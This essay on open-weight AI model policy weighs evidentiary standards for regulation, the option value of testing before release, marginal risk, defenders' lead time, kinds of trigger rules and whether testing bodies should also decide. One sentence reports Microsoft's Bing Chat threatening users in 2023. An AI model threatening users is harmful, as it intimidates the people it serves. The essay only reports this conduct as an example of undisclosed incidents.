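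*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, argues that before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures, the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". A ban on open weights would be such a measure. It could cut off researchers' access to models and push investment and skilled people abroad, and these losses would be hard to reverse if the danger proved small. The paper also calls for research on AI's marginal risk for each kind of harm, and for a plan that matches possible policies to different conditions.

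In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study the effects easiest to measure, and many have worked for, or received money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

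A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

Some evidence never exists unless the law requires it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. A company that follows this advice has less to hand over when a government asks for proof.

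Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce evidence.

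They list 15 such measures, including registering leading models, reporting risk assessments and incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and five partly in place. The UK and the United States each had only one fully in place, a testing institute.

California has since moved in this direction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

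The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group asks for strong evidence only before highly committal measures, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues object that it did not say what regulators should do about these proposals and that its goals are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met.

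Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and point out that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article critically, but they do not refute it. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence. Much of the evidence on open-weight models and biological weapons is still missing, and people can ask for it in good faith.

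Critics often object that process rules burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. On the first objection, Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take many of the steps such rules require. On the second, they reply that if the information later persuades a legislature to restrict something, the evidence has served its purpose. The first reply is less convincing for small open-weight developers, which may have made no such promises.

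Badly written process rules can also act as a ban on open weights. A developer cannot monitor people who run its model on their own machines, so a strict duty to monitor all use would make publishing the weights illegal in practice. Under a workable version, developers would report what they test before release, and hosting companies would report the misuse they detect afterwards.

### The value of testing before an irreversible step

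Two economics papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, explain why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to build on natural land. An owner who waits a year can learn more about what the land is worth and still build, but one who builds now cannot restore the land if it turns out to have been more valuable untouched. Waiting therefore has value, often called option value, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

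The same reasoning applies to a model's weights. Suppose that publishing a certain model would bring benefits of 100, in any unit. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would also cause harm of 1,500. Publishing immediately is then worth, on average:

100 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 25

The developer could test the model first and publish it only if it passes, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 10. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

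| Outcome | Chance | Value if it happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model passes | 85.5% | 90 | 77.0 |
| Safe model fails | 9.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous model fails | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous model passes | 1% | 90 − 1,500 = −1,410 | −14.1 |

Testing first is worth about 63, two and a half times as much as publishing immediately. Testing is worth more even though it blocks more than twice as many safe models as dangerous ones, because a mistaken release is much worse than a mistaken delay.

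If the other numbers stay the same, testing is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.7%, so the 5% estimate does not need to be exact. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 3% or 10% can still agree to test.

But waiting has no value if nobody learns anything from it. A test that failed 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would be no better than choosing at random, and testing first would be worth only 13.5. In this example, the test must catch at least 26% of dangerous models to justify the delay. That seems achievable for hacking, where simulated attacks are fairly informative. It is less certain for biology, where evaluators know much less about whether a model's answers help anyone.

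The test result also has to be able to change the developer's decision. If the developer will publish the model regardless, testing is worth 90 − 75 = 15, less than publishing immediately. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point about the June 2026 order. Geo News quotes him as saying that voluntary frameworks are not enough and that the government must be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

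But tests can be useful even without the power to block a release. Suppose that software makers and hospitals prepare when a model fails a test, and that this halves the harm from every dangerous model the test catches. Testing is then worth 45 even if the developer publishes every model. This matters for Western governments, which cannot stop a Chinese release but can warn the people it would affect.

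There is less reason to wait with a closed model. If its developer could detect misuse and withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm had occurred, releasing it immediately would be worth between 87.5 and 92.5, depending on how much of the benefit was lost in the withdrawal, compared with about 76 for testing first. A government can therefore reasonably ask for more testing before an open-weight release than before a closed one of the same ability, although the very large harms that some people fear from closed models might happen too quickly for a withdrawal.

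NTIA argued in 2024 that releasing models also produces evidence, so banning open weights would prevent researchers and regulators from learning about them. But a developer that widens access gradually can often get much of the same information before it publishes the weights, so waiting to publish can still bring new information.

Option value also supports part of the argument from Bommasani's group, because a law can be hard to reverse too. Companies that have moved abroad may not return, and firms that profit from a restriction will lobby to keep it. A short delay keeps the weights private and avoids most of this danger, whereas a permanent ban avoids only the danger from release.

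### When another developer will release a similar model

Developers often argue that holding back a model is pointless if someone else will soon publish one just as good. If there is a 90% chance of this, publishing the model in the example would add only a tenth of the harm, or 150 instead of 1,500. Publishing immediately would then be worth 92.5 and testing first only about 76, so by this argument, testing seems to be a waste of time.

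But if people will probably get an equally good model anyway, this release also adds less benefit. If the added benefit falls to a tenth too, it is 10, and the loss from delay is 1. Publishing immediately is then worth 2.5, and testing first is worth about 6.3. These numbers are all a tenth of those in the original example, so testing first is still better by the same proportion.

An assessment of marginal risk is incomplete without an assessment of marginal benefit, and NTIA's standard for acting includes both. If someone counts the full benefits of a release but discounts its harm because rivals will cause it anyway, almost any release can look worthwhile.

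The benefits do not always shrink as much as the harm. An American open-weight model might attract companies that would refuse to use an equally good Chinese one, and a model with a permissive licence might help firms that a rival's licence excludes. In the example, if the added harm falls to a tenth, publishing immediately is better if at least 27 of the original 100 units of benefit depend on this release. A developer that relies on the argument should explain which benefits its users could not get from the rival model.

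The 90% figure also depends on who is deciding. A single developer can do little about its rivals' plans. But if two developers each publish because they expect the other to, a rule covering both could stop both releases, so the government writing the rule cannot treat either release as inevitable. The US government could apply such a rule to two American companies but not to Moonshot, while the Chinese government could apply one to most of the leading open-weight developers.

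### Fitting the work into the lag

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, the government can test the ability, decide what to do and help people prepare before a similar open-weight model appears.

If testing takes one month, deciding three and preparing defences four, the whole process takes eight months when the steps are done one after another. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so one comparable to the tested model would arrive one to four months before the defences were ready.

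These durations are invented, but recent events suggest they are reasonable. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 within about a month of the model's release. The June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to design a testing framework, before they had decided on any particular model. Hospitals and water companies can take much longer than four months to put defences in place.

Governments can save time by doing some of the work in parallel or in advance:

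| Arrangement | Months from the closed model's release until defences are ready |
|---|---|
| Test, then decide, then prepare | 8 |
| Test, then prepare while officials decide | 5 |
| Test during a month of access before release, then prepare while officials decide | 4 |

Even the fastest of these only just fits within the shortest lag. Better tests and quicker decisions cannot reduce the total below four months, because the defences alone take that long. To do better, the government would have to start preparing before any model shows the ability, for example by paying to replace old systems. Such repairs also protect against human attackers, so less evidence about AI is needed to justify them than to justify restricting models.

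The lag is also estimated from past models, and the next open-weight release could come sooner. A government that plans around the average lag will be late about half the time, so it should plan around the short end of the range.

If officials wait until the open-weight model appears, they may have only days to act. NIST and its British partners had time to warn people about Kimi K3 before its weights were due, but a decision that took three months would have come far too late.

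### Choosing a rule

Governments can also save time by deciding in advance what will trigger a response. The main kinds of rule differ in how quickly they work and in what happens if the government misjudges the danger.

| Rule | Speed once evidence appears | If the danger proves small | If the danger proves real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Immediate | It keeps covering harmless models until someone changes it | Efficient models may stay below it |
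| If-then commitment | As long as the agreed test takes | It costs little, since nobody acts until a model meets the condition | It works if the test measures the right ability and people keep to the commitment |
| Temporary measure | Days, if the legal power exists | It costs a delay, provided the measure really ends | It gains time for tests and repairs |
| Duty to report | Immediate | It costs paperwork | It warns officials but stops nothing |

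Fixed thresholds go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the 2023 order, has too few weights to meet the order's definition of a dual-use model, yet NTIA notes that it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

The harm from setting a threshold too low depends on what the threshold triggers. Casper and colleagues argue that if it triggers only a duty to register, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A ban triggered by the same mistake would deprive people of a harmless model. Crude measures such as training compute are therefore good enough for deciding which models to examine, but a poor basis for deciding which ones to ban from publication.

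In an if-then commitment, a government or company decides how it will respond to a particular ability before any model has it. NTIA's weapons example works this way, and several AI companies have adopted similar policies for their own models. A government could commit, for instance, to starting an emergency repair programme within two weeks if any model completes at least five of ten attacks on a simulated company network. By July 2026 the best closed models had met that condition, but Kimi K3 had not.

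Such conditions need enough test runs that chance alone is unlikely to meet them. A model with a true success rate of 40% would complete five or more of ten attacks 37% of the time, triggering the programme by luck. With 50 runs and the same pass mark of one half, this would happen only about 10% of the time. A false alarm is tolerable when the response is to repair software, which is useful anyway, but officials should want the larger test before banning a model.

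The other weakness is that whoever makes a commitment can usually change it. A company may rewrite its policy when a rival gets ahead, and officials may find reasons why a result does not count. Publishing the condition in advance at least lets outsiders notice when this happens.

Temporary measures give a government time to learn more without committing it to a permanent policy. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-2 in 2019, withholding the largest version in February because it feared misuse. It released smaller versions in stages and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fears proved exaggerated, and acting on them delayed the full release by nine months.

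The US government acted much faster against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Commerce Department sent a letter demanding export licences only days after the models' release. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in mid-July.

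Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that one of the powers behind the letter allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. It adds that treating access to a model as an export was new. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, and it restored access in stages that officials decided as they went along. With an expiry date, customers would have known when to expect the models back, and the government would have had to justify any extension.

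Expiry dates do not always keep measures temporary. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire after four years, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A hold on a model would be more likely to end on time if officials had to present new evidence to extend it.

Reversible measures can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the restrictions on closed models made some companies more interested in open-weight ones, which no government can switch off. Its evidence is mostly interviews. It also cites a fall in the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the routing service OpenRouter, from 55% to 33% between January and June, but most of that period came before the restrictions. If the effect is real, frequent short bans on closed models could speed up the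 adoption of open-weight models.

An expiry date on a hold limits how long the release of a safe open-weight model can be delayed, for example to 60 days. But it also allows a dangerous model to be released if the testing body has too few staff to finish its work in time, and that release is permanent. A law that creates such holds should therefore also fund the tests.

Reporting requirements are the least burdensome rules, and they supply the evidence that the other rules depend on. They have little effect on foreign developers with no business in the country, and a report does not prevent a release. But a government that receives a developer's test results a month before publication can begin its own work a month earlier.

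### Whether the testing body should also decide

Under the June 2026 order, the NSA helps write the cyber test and decides which models cross the threshold. If Congress later allowed the government to block releases, the same agency could write the test, apply it and block the models that cross the threshold.

Having one agency both assess evidence and act on it saves time, since the people who understand the results do not have to explain them to another agency. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, both assesses the evidence on new medicines and decides whether to approve them. But the public blames its officials more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one, and critics say this makes them too cautious. An AI testing body with the power to block models would face similar pressure to reject safe ones.

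Separating the roles would also help the testing body get information. Companies that now voluntarily give the US and UK bodies access might share less with an agency that could use the results to stop a release. A law requiring access would reduce this problem for domestic companies but not for most foreign ones.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US regulators, distinguishes issue advocates, whose evidence narrows the choice towards a policy they favour, from honest brokers, whose evidence widens the range of options. A testing body that recommends a ban has become an advocate, and opponents of the ban will have a reason to distrust its measurements. It can avoid this by reporting what a model can do, how uncertain the result is and what each possible response might achieve.

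The roles cannot be separated completely, because designing a test involves weighing harms against benefits. In the earlier example, the test caught 80% of dangerous models and failed 10% of safe ones. A stricter pass mark might catch 90% but fail 25% of the safe models. Which is better depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the benefits of open models, and testers have no special authority to decide that. They could report the error rates for several pass marks and leave the choice to officials who answer to the public.

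Decision-makers might ignore a testing body that has no power of its own, as happened when CAISI's results on DeepSeek-R1 stayed inside the government for months. Congress could partly address this by borrowing a rule from American transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and cannot impose the changes it recommends, but the law requires the Transportation Secretary to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Congress could require a similar answer whenever a model crosses a published threshold. The deadline would have to be much shorter for open-weight models, because the lag may last only four months and a 90-day wait would take up three of them.
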